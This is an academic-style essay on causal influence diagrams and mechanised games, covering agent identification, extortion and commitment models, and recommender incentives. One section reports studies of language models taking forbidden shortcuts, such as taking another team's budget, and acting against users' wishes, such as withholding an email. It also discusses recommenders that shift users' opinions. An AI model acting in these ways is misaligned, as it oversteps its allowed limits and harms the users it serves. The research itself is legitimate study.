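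Suppose going left leads to a state worth 10 and going right leads to a state worth 0. The critic learns to estimate 10 and 0, and the actor goes left. If the experimenter swaps the two destinations, the critic learns to estimate 0 and 10, and the actor switches to the right. But if the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed while swapping the destinations, the estimates remain 10 and 0 and the actor keeps going left. The actor's rule therefore responds to how the environment works only through the critic's rule, so the graph has arrows from S̃ to Q̃ and from Q̃ to Ã but none from S̃ to Ã.

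A modeller who overlooked this could draw the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a mechanical step. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's estimate to its payoff, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence either. In practice, the actor and critic together steer the environment towards reward. Kenton and colleagues report that the researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility of this mistake in 2019 as a reason to doubt using influence diagrams to analyse incentives. The experimental procedure avoids the mistake by identifying both agents. A coarser model that leaves out the critic is also accurate, and it contains a single agent that acts to obtain the reward.

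### How the procedure can go wrong

An agent that does not notice an intervention will not adapt to it, and the experimenter may conclude that there is no arrow. For example, a target who never hears about the threatener's rule would appear not to care about it. This problem is easiest to avoid with people, because the experimenter can tell them what has changed, whereas a mouse has to find out through repeated trials. A negative result is therefore informative only if there is separate evidence that the agent knew of the change.

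Other systems could not adapt even if the information reached them. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the new device, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that produced it together count as an agent. Similarly, a trained neural network whose parameters no longer change does not adapt to a new environment, but repeating the training there would produce a different policy. The result of the experiment therefore depends on whether the experimenter intervenes before or after the design or training.

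*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) draws a narrower boundary. It also requires agents to adapt, but it excludes thermostats and leaves their designers out of the analysis. It treats agency as a matter of degree and gives the example of robotic grippers that adjust their behaviour when one of them becomes less responsive. Kenton and colleagues defend the wider boundary by arguing that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

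The choice of variables also affects the labels. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. A manufacturer makes the thermometer from the blueprint, and it then gives a correct or incorrect reading.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
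| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

When a decision is missing from the model, the procedure labels its children as decisions, and when a payoff is missing, it labels the payoff's parents as payoffs. All three descriptions of the thermometer are reasonable.

In the demand game, an omission causes worse errors. Suppose a modeller records both acts and the threatener's payoff but leaves out the target's payoff. The target's rule still responds to the threatener's rule when harm has no effect on the threatener's payoff, but it stops responding when the threatener's act does not depend on what the target did, because paying then achieves nothing. The edge from Ã to B̃ now meets both conditions for a terminal edge, so the procedure labels the threatener's act as both a decision and something the target values for its own sake. It also assigns the threatener and the target to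 a single agent, because terminal edges now connect Ũ₁ to Ã and Ã to B̃.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further than the thermometer example and argues that the same system can count as an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels are relative to a choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) finds other faults in the procedure. Among them, it depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of mechanism variables, requires the payoffs to be among the variables, and gives a yes-or-no answer although goal-directedness comes in degrees. The paper's alternative measures how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that the system is pursuing a given payoff. This measure doesn't use mechanism variables, which is a drawback for studying threats because the graph then has no arrow to show one rule's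 influence on another.

A final kind of error occurs when agents share a payoff. In an assistance game, a human who knows their own preferences makes two choices, and a robot that sees those choices but not the preferences makes two of its own. Both receive the same payoff. Terminal edges run from the payoff's mechanism to all four decision rules, so the procedure merges the human and the robot into one agent. The mechanism edges are still correct, but the rule for grouping decisions causes the mistake. Kenton and colleagues suggest that testing what each decision-maker remembers might separate the two. The first assumption rules out this case, along with any agent that can affect its own payoff only through another agent's rule.

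### Experiments on AI systems

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full procedure on an AI system. The closest experiments alter what a system's actions achieve and record whether its actions change, without measuring its decision rule directly.

Several experiments make the change without announcing it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the matching rule changes after a run of correct answers. Language models typically reacted more strongly than humans to both positive and negative feedback, which suggests they adapted faster.

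*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that, in both humans and language models, accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after a hidden switch and recovered after a single error. However, the researchers included only sessions where accuracy was above chance on the trial after the error, so the result shows that the models can adapt this quickly, but not how often they do.

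The results were much weaker for Centaur, a language model trained to imitate human choices in psychology experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), the model chose repeatedly between two options, and after trial 50 the experimenters swapped which one gave the higher reward. Centaur's preference reversed only weakly on average, and in some runs it did not reverse at all. In the same study, a simple model based on repeating earlier choices predicted behaviour on this task reasonably well, so predicting behaviour well is poor evidence that a model adapts when rewards change.

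A larger test, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), gave eight language models a series of cases from fields such as finance and healthcare and asked them to choose one of four actions in each. A hidden rule determined the best action, and the models could test cases of their own to try to find it. Partway through, the rule changed without warning: one relevant factor was replaced by another, and a second factor began to count in the opposite direction. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect play scores 100%, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9%.

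Wang and colleagues also ran the test without changing the rule, and scores rose by 6.2 percentage points on average. The gain was 14.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but less than 1 point for the weakest models, which had learned too little of the first rule to lose much when it changed. Keeping the earlier cases visible gave the models more evidence and raised average scores by 9.4 points. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding out how the environment worked, which is the problem of the unnoticed intervention.

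In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's goal the same but broke one assumption behind a strategy that had worked, such as where a resource was or how a tool behaved. The agents often came across evidence of the change without working out its cause or revising their strategy.

Two other studies varied whether a questionable action would be useful. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget. When the shortcut was permitted, the models took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and under 1% if it was useless, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. When the shortcut was forbidden, blocking the official procedure increased the number of runs in which the models took the shortcut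 from 4 to 37 out of 210.

These comparisons come close to a mechanism intervention because they change what an action achieves while holding permission fixed. But two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the study's 86 shortcuts, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The latter two may still have adapted, since a count of shortcuts captures only one part of a decision rule. When the official procedure was blocked in the budget task, for example, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

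In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) found less sensitivity to consequences. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, where the models had opportunities to act against their users' wishes. One of the twelve features they varied was whether such an action would work. For example, withholding an email would not work if its sender was due to meet the recipient later that day. This feature had only small effects, which they read as some evidence that consequences were not the main driver of the behaviour. They caution that the cues were often subtle and that they do not know whether the models detected them. The contrast with Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' results may therefore reflect how visible the change was rather than how sensitive the models were to consequences.

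Experiments can also test the distinction between goals and means. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model moved around a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. But it was also drawn towards keys that opened nothing, which an agent that valued keys only as a means would have ignored. The paper conjectures that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

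*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a related experiment, based on a method that psychologists use to tell goal-directed actions from habits. After an agent has learned to earn a reward, the experimenter makes the reward worthless, either silently or with an announcement. A goal-directed agent stops pursuing the reward instead of continuing out of habit. Running both versions would help distinguish an agent that doesn't notice the change from one that notices but doesn't adapt.

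Any of these results is hard to translate into mechanism edges, because a language model's parameters usually stay fixed during a test. If the model's decision rule maps its entire input to an action, the rule never changes, and the experiments only vary the input. If the description of the environment is treated as background, and the rule covers only what the model does within that environment, the same results show the rule adapting. The modeller has to choose between these definitions of the rule before drawing the graph.

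Games played by computer programs allow a more direct test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models submit programs instead of actions and tracked how the programs adapted over repeated games. A program specifies a player's whole decision rule. In the demand game, an experimenter could impose "never harm" or "harm only if refused" as the threatener's program and ask a model to write the target's. If the target's program changed when the threatener's did, that would be direct evidence of an arrow from Ã to B̃. But the target's program must not be able to read the threatener's during play, because the threatener's rule would then belong in the object-level graph.

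## Separating influence on a rule from influence on a decision

One agent can change what another does in two ways. It can give the other agent something new to respond to without changing that agent's decision rule. For example, a driver who brakes makes the driver behind brake too, although neither has changed their driving habits. It can also change the other agent's rule. If a driver is known for braking without warning, people who recognise the car leave more space behind it, even on days when it never brakes.

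In a mechanised graph, the object-level route runs from one agent's decision to the other's through ordinary variables, with the other agent's rule held constant. The rule route runs from one agent's rule to the other agent's rule, then to that agent's decision. For the threatener's influence on the target, the rule route is Ã → B̃ → B.

### A test for each route

To test the object-level route, an experimenter waits until both agents have fixed their rules, then forces the first agent's decision to take different values. Neither rule can adapt, so any change in the second agent's decision must come through object-level variables.

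To test the rule route, the experimenter imposes one rule on the first agent and then another, each time making sure the second agent knows the imposed rule before choosing its own. The second agent's decision can change even if its rule does not, because the first agent may act differently under a new rule and the second agent may respond to those acts. The experimenter therefore repeats the test with the second agent's rule held fixed. Any effect on the decision that remains came through object-level variables, and the rest came through the second agent's rule.

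The two tests are closely related, but they differ when other agents can adapt. Kenton and colleagues point out that an object-level intervention is equivalent to changing a variable's mechanism while preventing the change from affecting any other mechanism. Hammond and colleagues add that the two kinds of intervention are essentially the same when there is only one agent and it remembers enough of its earlier decisions and observations.

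### Both tests on the demand game

The starting point is the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the target refuses and the threatener never harms.

| What the experimenter changes | Target's choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | (0, 0) |
| Forces the harm after both agents have fixed their rules | Refuses | (−1, −5) |
| Fixes the threatener's rule as "harm only if refused", in the target's sight | Pays | (3, −3) |
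| Fixes the same rule, but holds the target's rule at "refuse" | Refuses | (−1, −5) |

Forcing the harm makes both agents worse off but does not change the target's choice, so the threatener cannot influence the target at the object level. Fixing the threatener's rule in advance changes the target's choice from refusal to payment. This effect works entirely through the target's rule, since it disappears when that rule cannot adapt, as the last row shows. The result would be the same if the threatener adopted its rule in secret.

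The same act can also have different effects depending on when the target learns of it. Suppose the threatener's rule is "harm only if refused" and the target pays. If an outsider forces the threatener to harm the target anyway, once and without warning, the target still pays and the payoffs are (2, −8). If the target had known in advance that it would be harmed whatever it did, it would have refused, and the payoffs would have been (−1, −5).

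The target influences the threatener by the object-level route. If the threatener's rule is "harm only if refused", paying prevents the harm without changing that rule. The two agents therefore influence each other by different routes.

A change to the object-level graph can stop the threatener's rule from influencing the target's rule. Suppose the target acquires complete protection from the harm before it chooses its rule. The threatener's act then has no effect on the target's payoff, so the arrow from Ã to B̃ disappears and the target refuses to pay regardless of the threatener's rule. If the target gets the protection only after it has settled on paying, it still pays. Mishra and colleagues prove that object-level interventions can remove mechanism edges. They measure an edge's robustness by the smallest number of object-level variables on which someone must intervene to break it, and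 that number is one in the demand game.

### When the two routes have opposite effects

In some games, an agent can influence another by both routes at once, as in the version of the demand game where some targets have a guard that the threatener cannot see. Suppose one target in ten has a guard, and only those targets refuse. The threatener then leaves alone anyone who refuses.

If a single unguarded target now refuses, the threatener's rule stays the same and the bluff succeeds through the object-level route. But if all targets refused and the threatener knew this, it would change its rule to harming those who refuse, because so few of them would have a guard, and bluffing would fail.

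Hammond and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the example of a worker who may go to university before applying to a firm. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

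In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the firm's rule is to hire non-graduates and reject graduates. If an outsider sends the worker to university and the firm doesn't know about the intervention, the firm applies its existing rule and rejects the worker, whose expected payoff is −1.5. In other equilibria, the firm would hire a graduate, and the same intervention gives the worker an expected payoff of 3.5.

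Hammond and colleagues compare this with a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. The firm knows about the lottery, so it learns nothing from a degree and hires everyone, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 4.25. The two interventions also differ in how many workers go to university, but the firm's knowledge matters even when that number is the same. If the firm knew that every worker had to go, it would again hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff would be 3.5. In the equilibrium where the firm would otherwise reject graduates, its knowledge of this requirement therefore raises the worker's expected payoff by 5.

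### An agent whose act cannot affect its own payoff

Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which an agent can affect its own payoff only by influencing the other agent's decision rule. The first agent makes decision A, which affects the other agent's payoff but not its own. The other agent makes decision B, which affects the first agent's payoff, Uᴬ. They call Uᴬ a "non-descendant utility" because it is not downstream of A. However, it is downstream of the first agent's rule, Ã, by the path Ã → B̃ → B → Uᴬ.

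The demand game becomes a case of this kind if causing harm does not reduce the threatener's payoff. The threatener then receives 3 if the target pays and 0 if the target refuses, whatever the threatener does afterwards. The threatener's act no longer affects its payoff, but its rule still does, because the target responds to the rule.

Under the assumptions of Kenton and colleagues' procedure for identifying agents, the threatener cannot exploit this. Each agent takes the other agents' rules as given, and when the target's rule is held constant, harming and not harming are equally good for the threatener. It breaks the tie with a fixed order of preference, so it keeps the same rule however its payoffs change. If "never harm" comes first in that order, it never gets paid. If "harm only if refused" happens to come first, it collects 3 every time.

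The threatener's rule does not respond to the threatener's payoffs, so the procedure finds no terminal edge between them. It labels the threatener's decision and payoff as chance events, and the resulting game graph shows only one agent, a target facing a hazard. Kenton and colleagues consider the mechanised graph accurate, including the arrow from Ã to B̃. The error arises when the procedure converts that graph into a game graph.

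This case also shows why the procedure succeeds in the original demand game. There, the threatener's act affects its own payoff only through the 1 unit it loses by harming. The procedure identifies the threatener as an agent because its rule responds to that loss. The payment that the threat is meant to secure plays no part in the identification.

Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents, contrary to the assumptions, learn to influence their payoffs through their decision rules. They also leave open how to extend the procedure to such agents and to payoffs that are not downstream of a decision.

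How an agent learns probably matters for the first question. Suppose a threatener plays many rounds and loses nothing by harming the target. If it compares the payoffs from harming and not harming after a refusal, it finds that both are 0 and learns nothing from the comparison. If it instead follows each rule long enough for the target to adapt, it finds that "never harm" brings 0 per round and "harm only if refused" brings 3, so it can discover extortion without understanding why it works.

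The second question is difficult partly because testing whether the threatener's rule responds to its payoffs involves holding every other mechanism fixed, including the target's rule. A threatener who knows this has no reason to try to influence the target, and may stop adapting during the test. Detecting this kind of agent requires an experiment in which the target's rule can respond.

### A recommender with no apparent incentive

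The recommender example shows that an ordinary influence diagram can also miss a dependence on how people change. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) considers a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change those opinions, for example because a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

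They test for such an incentive by looking for a path from the decision to the payoff through the variable in question. Here, the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. To break it, they proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analysed the same design and concluded that it gives the system no incentive to control the user's opinions.

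Kenton and colleagues object that this conclusion may not hold if engineers fit the model to past user data, as they often do. Suppose that people who see angry political posts come to like them and click on more. The data will include those extra clicks, so the model will predict many clicks for angry posts and the system will recommend them. If people tended to lose interest instead, the model would predict fewer clicks and the system would recommend something else.

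In the mechanised graph, this is a path from the mechanism for the user's later opinions, through the mechanism for the system's payoff, to the system's decision rule. Changing how users in general react affects that rule once the engineers have refitted the model, whereas changing one user's opinions after a recommendation does not affect the system's reward, because the reward depends on the earlier model.

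Kenton and colleagues interpret the path as a sign that the system influences users in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to how its recommendations change them. The path establishes this adaptation, but we need a separate test to tell whether the system made its recommendations in order to change users.

Carey and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They warned that the click predictions must not include the effect of changing users' opinions, and suggested either a model that treats posts as independent of one another or a model trained by showing each user only one post.

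Kenton and colleagues recommend using influence diagrams to analyse incentives only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. This condition is not sufficient for analysing threats, because the demand game meets it and yet its ordinary graph has no path from the threatener's decision to the target's. Everitt and colleagues designed their tests for diagrams with a single decision, so the tests do not cover influence through another agent's rule.

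Removing an incentive also does not necessarily remove the effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reports simulations of recommenders whose users returned more often when they received good recommendations. By default, the system gradually attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. Training it on an objective that gave it no incentive to do so slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it. Preferences shifted faster when users saw the same topic repeatedly, which happened whenever the system predicted their interests accurately.

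### Can a rule be redrawn as an earlier choice?

One objection is that the distinction between the two routes is only bookkeeping. A modeller could add an object-level variable R at the start of the demand game, representing the threatener's choice among its four pure rules. The target observes R and then pays or refuses, and the threatener's later act follows the rule it chose. The target now has a fixed rule of its own, which is to pay if R is "harm only if refused" and to refuse otherwise. The threatener's rule, which previously influenced the target's rule, is now an ordinary input to the target's decision.

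The formal framework permits this. Mishra and colleagues include adding an object-level variable among the four basic operations from which they build every intervention.

But the new graph describes a different game, because the extra variable lets the threatener bind itself. In the original game, the target's rule responds to the threatener's, while a subgame perfect threatener's rule does not respond to the target's. The redrawn game reverses the arrow between the two rules. Once the target can observe R, it no longer needs to know how the threatener chooses R, but the threatener now needs to know how the target will react to each possible choice. The predicted payoffs also change, from (0, 0) in the original game, where the threatener never harms, to (3, −3) in the redrawn game, where it chooses "harm only if refused" without any outside intervention.

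Kenton and colleagues interpret mechanisms as the patterns that persist across rounds of repeated play, which allows another reply. Once behaviour has settled, an experimenter can test which drawing is right by changing the threatener's rule for a single round. The target responds in that round if it observes the rule during play, as in the redrawn game, but if it learns only from earlier rounds, it responds only after the change has lasted long enough for it to adapt.

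Repeated play also shows where the objection has force. Kenton and colleagues derive a mechanism edge from object-level events, using a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. They first draw two rounds separately. The process that generates rewards determines the reward in round one, which affects the program's rule in round two. They then remove the round-one choice and reward from the graph, leaving a direct arrow from the reward process to the later rule. Finally, they merge the mechanisms from the two rounds, so that intervening on a merged mechanism changes it in both rounds.

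The arrow from Ã to B̃ can arise in the same way. If the target refuses in an early round and the threatener harms it, the target may remember this and pay in later rounds. At this level of detail, the threatener influenced the target's rule through an ordinary act that the target observed. The arrow between the rules summarises that history. Whether an influence counts as object-level depends on what the modeller treats as one round.

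The objection is strongest for one-off threats, because the target has no earlier rounds to learn from. Hammond and colleagues distinguish their two kinds of intervention by what agents know when they decide, not by the order of play. But a target who faces a single demand still has to learn the threatener's rule somehow, perhaps from a letter, and receiving a letter is an object-level event.

If the letter always states the threatener's true rule, a modeller can either include it as a variable or leave it out and draw an arrow from Ã to B̃. Both graphs predict that the target pays when the rule is "harm only if refused". Their predictions differ if the letter might be false. Suppose the threatener writes that it will punish a refusal but does not intend to. The graph that omits the letter predicts that the target responds to the true rule and refuses, whereas the graph that includes it predicts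 that the target pays if it believes the letter. A modeller therefore has to include the letter to represent such a bluff.

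## Modelling a commitment as a change to a decision rule

A threat influences the target's decision rule only if the threatener will follow its own rule even when doing so leaves it worse off, so the threatener has to commit to that rule. Mishra and colleagues model a commitment as an intervention that fixes the committing agent's decision rule. They apply this to a Stackelberg (leader-follower) game, in which the leader commits to a rule and the follower responds.

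### What a leader gains by committing

In their example, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left or Right, without seeing each other's choice. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Leader plays Bottom | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |

Without a commitment, the leader plays Top, which gives it 1 more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2.

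The object-level graph has no arrow between the two decisions, but the mechanised graph has arrows in both directions between the two decision rules, because each agent's payoff depends on what the other does. A commitment to Bottom is the intervention do(leader's rule = Bottom). It removes the arrows into the leader's rule and keeps the arrow from that rule to the follower's. The follower adapts by playing Right, and the leader gets 3. The leader would now get 4 by switching to Top, so this result depends on the commitment being binding.

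The leader does better still by committing to a mixture. Suppose it plays Top with probability *t*. The follower then expects *t* from Left and 2(1 − *t*) from Right, so Right is at least as good when *t* is at most 2/3. While the follower plays Right, the leader expects 4*t* + 3(1 − *t*) = 3 + *t*. An even mixture gives the leader 3.5, and playing Top two thirds of the time gives it 11/3 (about 3.67). If *t* goes above 2/3, the follower switches to Left and the leader expects only 1 + *t*, which is at most 2.

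The follower gets 2 when the leader commits to Bottom, 1 when the leader commits to the even mixture, and 2/3 when *t* is 2/3. With no commitment the follower gets 1, so the commitment that is best for the leader leaves the follower worse off.

When *t* is exactly 2/3, the follower expects the same payoff from Left and Right, and the leader gets 11/3 only if the follower plays Right. If the follower plays Left, the leader gets 5/3, which is less than it would get without committing. A leader who cannot count on the follower choosing Right when indifferent can play Top slightly less often. If it plays Top 65% of the time, for example, the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader gets 3.65.

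Mixed commitments are normally fragile in this way. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) considered games in which both agents' payoffs are drawn from continuous distributions. They proved that, with probability one, the leader's best commitment is either a single action that does not depend on a tie-break or a mixture that does.

### Seen and unseen commitments

Mishra and colleagues call an intervention visible to an agent if the agent has a chance to adapt its policy to it. If the leader commits to Bottom without the follower's knowledge, the follower still plays Left and the leader gets 1. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own payoff table gives 1.)

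A hidden commitment cannhelp a leader who was already playing a best response to the follower's rule, because that rule stays the same. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, similarly concludes that a leader whom the follower cannot observe has no real lead.

Visibility allows for cases between a mechanism intervention and an object-level one. In the same game, one agent may see all the changes, another some of them and a third none. Mishra and colleagues give a procedure for finding the outcome:

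1. Arrange the interventions in stages, and group the agents so that each group sees exactly the game that exists after one of the stages.
2. Apply the interventions in the first stage.
3. Find a rational outcome of the game as it now stands, and fix the rules of the agents who see no further than this stage.
4. Repeat for each later stage, then calculate what happens under the fixed rules.

The published listing, which Fox repeats in his thesis, swaps the second and third steps. In that order, each group would fix its rules before the last change it is supposed to see. The accompanying theorem requires the order above.

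With the hidden commitment to Bottom, the follower doesn't see the intervention, so its rule is fixed at Left before the procedure changes the leader's rule. With the visible commitment, the procedure changes the leader's rule before the follower's rule is fixed. If there are several rational outcomes, the procedure picks one at random. This happens when the leader commits to playing Top two thirds of the time, which leaves the follower with a tie. If every way for the follower to break the tie is equally likely, the leader expects 8/3, which is less than the 3 it would get by committing to Bottom.

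Sometimes each agent knows something that the other does not. Fox gives the example of a worker who has another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, and a firm that has a hiring quota it hasn't disclosed to the worker. The modeller applies the offer and fixes the worker's rule, then withdraws the offer, applies the quota and fixes the firm's rule. The modeller then restores the offer and calculates the final payoffs with both changes in place.

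Undoing an intervention can also represent a broken commitment. Suppose the leader visibly commits to Bottom, the follower settles on Right, and the leader then revokes the commitment unnoticed. The leader plays Top and gets 4, while the follower gets 0. A follower who suspected this would play Left, so the commitment has to be hard to revoke as well as visible.

### Commitments in the demand game

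Mishra and colleagues' procedure applies directly to the demand game, although they do not discuss extortion. The table assumes subgame perfection, and an agent who has not committed can still adapt to whatever it sees.

| Commitment | Who sees it | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener commits to "harm only if refused" | Target | (3, −3) |
| Threatener commits to "harm only if refused" | Nobody else | (−1, −5) |
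| Target commits to refusing | Threatener | (0, 0) |
| Both make these commitments | Neither sees the other's | (−1, −5) |

In the second row, the target expects the threatener never to harm anyone, so it refuses and suffers the harm. This result depends on subgame perfection. Under plain best response, the agents may already be in the equilibrium where the target pays because it expects harm after a refusal. A hidden commitment to harm after a refusal then changes nothing, and the payoffs are (3, −3).

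In the third row, the threatener gains nothing by harming a target who will refuse regardless. It could still bind itself to "harm only if refused", but it would get −1 instead of 0. Whichever agent first makes a visible commitment therefore gets its preferred outcome. The last row shows the danger of both agents trying to commit first.

A threatener may be unsure whether its commitment will reach the target. If the target learns of it with probability *v* and otherwise refuses as before, the threatener's expected payoff is 3*v* − (1 − *v*) = 4*v* − 1, so committing is worthwhile if *v* is greater than 1/4. This calculation covers only a target who either knows the threatener's rule or does not suspect it at all. It does not cover a target who half-believes a rumour, and Fox lists fine-grained subjective beliefs among the extensions that causal games still need.

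### Why an intervention is not a choice

An intervention comes from outside the system, so it models some commitments well. In a case study of the UK home insurance market, Hammond and colleagues consider a regulator's proposal to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The ban restricts the pricing rules that two competing firms can adopt, and the firms then choose the best rules that remain.

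In their model, the ban alone reduces a customer's average benefit from £52 to about £23, because the firms do better by charging more to customers who never switch than by competing for the rest. The regulator has no modelled decision or payoff, so it makes sense to treat the ban as a change from outside the model. A law against paying ransoms would be similar, since it would commit targets to refusing without their choosing to.

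The intervention do(Ã = harm only if refused) removes every arrow into Ã, including the arrow from the threatener's own payoffs. The resulting graph is therefore the same whether the threatener, who is part of the game, adopted the rule to get paid or someone else forced it to. In the leader-follower example, the analyst calculates the payoff from each commitment and identifies the best one, but the graph does not represent the leader making this comparison.

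Removing the intervention and assuming best response does not solve the problem, because an agent who best-responds takes the other agents' rules as given. If the follower's rule is Left, the leader gets 2 from Top and 1 from Bottom. If it is Right, the leader gets 4 from Top and 3 from Bottom. Neither Bottom nor any mixture that includes it is therefore ever a best response, even though committing to Bottom would raise the leader's payoff from 2 to 3 by changing the follower's rule from Left to Right.

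Even when the target is certain to pay, the threatener in the demand game is indifferent between "harm only if refused" and "never harm", so we cannot use best response to explain why it would bind itself.

Recent work on related models does not appear to fill this gap. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) represents deterrence as a two-agent influence diagram in which one agent decides whether to launch an aggressive operation. The intervention in its example comes after the agents have chosen their equilibrium strategies, so neither can adapt to it. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025) builds leader-follower games on structural causal models, with agents who may differ in how they reason about causes. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies a leader who makes a prediction and a follower who intervenes on variables. It cites Mishra and colleagues'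 treatment of commitment and notes that its own game could also be drawn as a causal game.

A modeller can include the leader's choice in the graph by adding a decision to commit, changing the leader's rationality relation, or adding a node for how the follower responds.

### Adding a decision to commit

The best-established approach is to model the commitment as a move in the game. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Before the sender learns this information, one or both of them can publicly and irrevocably commit to a payment scheme. In some versions they commit simultaneously, and in others one commits after seeing the other's commitment.

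The model has to permit commitments that can express a threat. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a type of game, introduced by Renou in 2009, in which each agent first restricts itself to some of its actions and then plays. In such a game, a threatener could commit to harming the target or to leaving it alone, but it could not make the harm depend on a refusal. The leader in the earlier example could restrict itself to Bottom and get 3, but it could not commit to a mixture. Conditional commitments allow harm to depend on a refusal, although they may require agents to reveal their strategies or even their source code.

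In the demand game, the added decision is the variable R from the redrawn game, where the threatener commits to one of its rules in view of the target. The threatener chooses "harm only if refused" because every other rule gives it a payoff of 0 or less. It would still choose this rule if committing reduced its payoff by less than 3 units.

Best response is now enough to explain the threatener's choice. The target's rule now lists a reaction to each value of R, so the threatener can take the rule as given and still compare how the target would react to different commitments. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the target refuses whatever it sees and the threatener chooses "never harm". Subgame perfection rules this out because the target's refusal isn't credible after a commitment to "harm only if refused", when the target would do better to pay.

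This approach is less suited to commitments that surprise the target. If the target cannot see R, the modeller removes the arrow from R to B. The equilibrium payoffs are then either (0, 0) or (3, −3), not the (−1, −5) that results from a hidden intervention, because in equilibrium the target knows that the threatener can commit and correctly predicts whether it will. An intervention is a better model when the target has not considered that the threatener might commit.

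The added decision is also a better fit for a threatener who signs a contract or hands a deposit to a third party than for one whose decision rule the target has learned from long experience.

### A rationality relation for a leader

Another option is to keep the original variables and change the assumption about how the threatener picks its rule. For each rule it could adopt, the threatener works out how the target would respond, then adopts the rule with the highest payoff given that response. This is the usual way to solve a leader-follower game, which Garrido-Merchán describes as optimising over the follower's best response. Hammond and colleagues do not define a rationality relation of this kind, but their framework allows one. The relation described here is a new combination of their framework and the leader-follower solution.

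Under the new relation, the threatener no longer takes the target's rule as given, so the graph has no arrow from B̃ to Ã. The threatener needs to know the target's payoffs to predict its response, so there is an arrow from Ũ₂ to Ã, which is absent under both subgame perfection and plain best response. For example, if harm lowered the target's payoff by only 2 units, an anticipating threatener would recognise that no threat could work and would do no harm after a refusal.

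Ties can leave an agent without a best rule, but a rationality relation has to allow at least one rule in every situation. If the follower in the earlier example breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader's best rule is to play Top two thirds of the time. If the follower breaks ties the other way, the leader has no best rule. It can get as close as it likes to 11/3 by moving *t* towards 2/3, but its payoff drops to 5/3 when *t* reaches 2/3. The modeller has to assume a favourable tie-break or let the leader settle for a rule whose payoff is within a small margin of 11/3.

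The demand game avoids the problem. The target is indifferent between paying and refusing when the probability of harm after a refusal is 3/5. The threatener can raise that probability to 1 without lowering its own payoff, because the target then pays and the threatener never has to carry out the harm.

The relation also assumes that the threatener can bind itself. The policy "harm only if refused" is not subgame perfect, and the graph does not show why the threatener would keep to it after a refusal. The added decision R makes the binding explicit, as does Schelling's device of a self-imposed penalty.

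Another problem arises if both agents anticipate in this way. The threatener adopts "harm only if refused" because it expects the target to give in to that rule. The target adopts "refuse" because it expects the threatener to do no harm once the target is bound to refuse. Neither adapts to the other as predicted, and the payoffs are (−1, −5). The modeller therefore has to decide in advance which agent leads.

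### A node for how the target responds

The anticipating threatener predicts the target's response from the target's payoffs, assuming the target is rational. But two targets with the same payoffs might respond differently. One might pay whenever that is cheaper, while the other refuses every demand on principle. In the published framework, how a target's rule responds is part of its rationality relation, which is an assumption of the model and not a variable, so no arrow can run from it to the threatener's rule.

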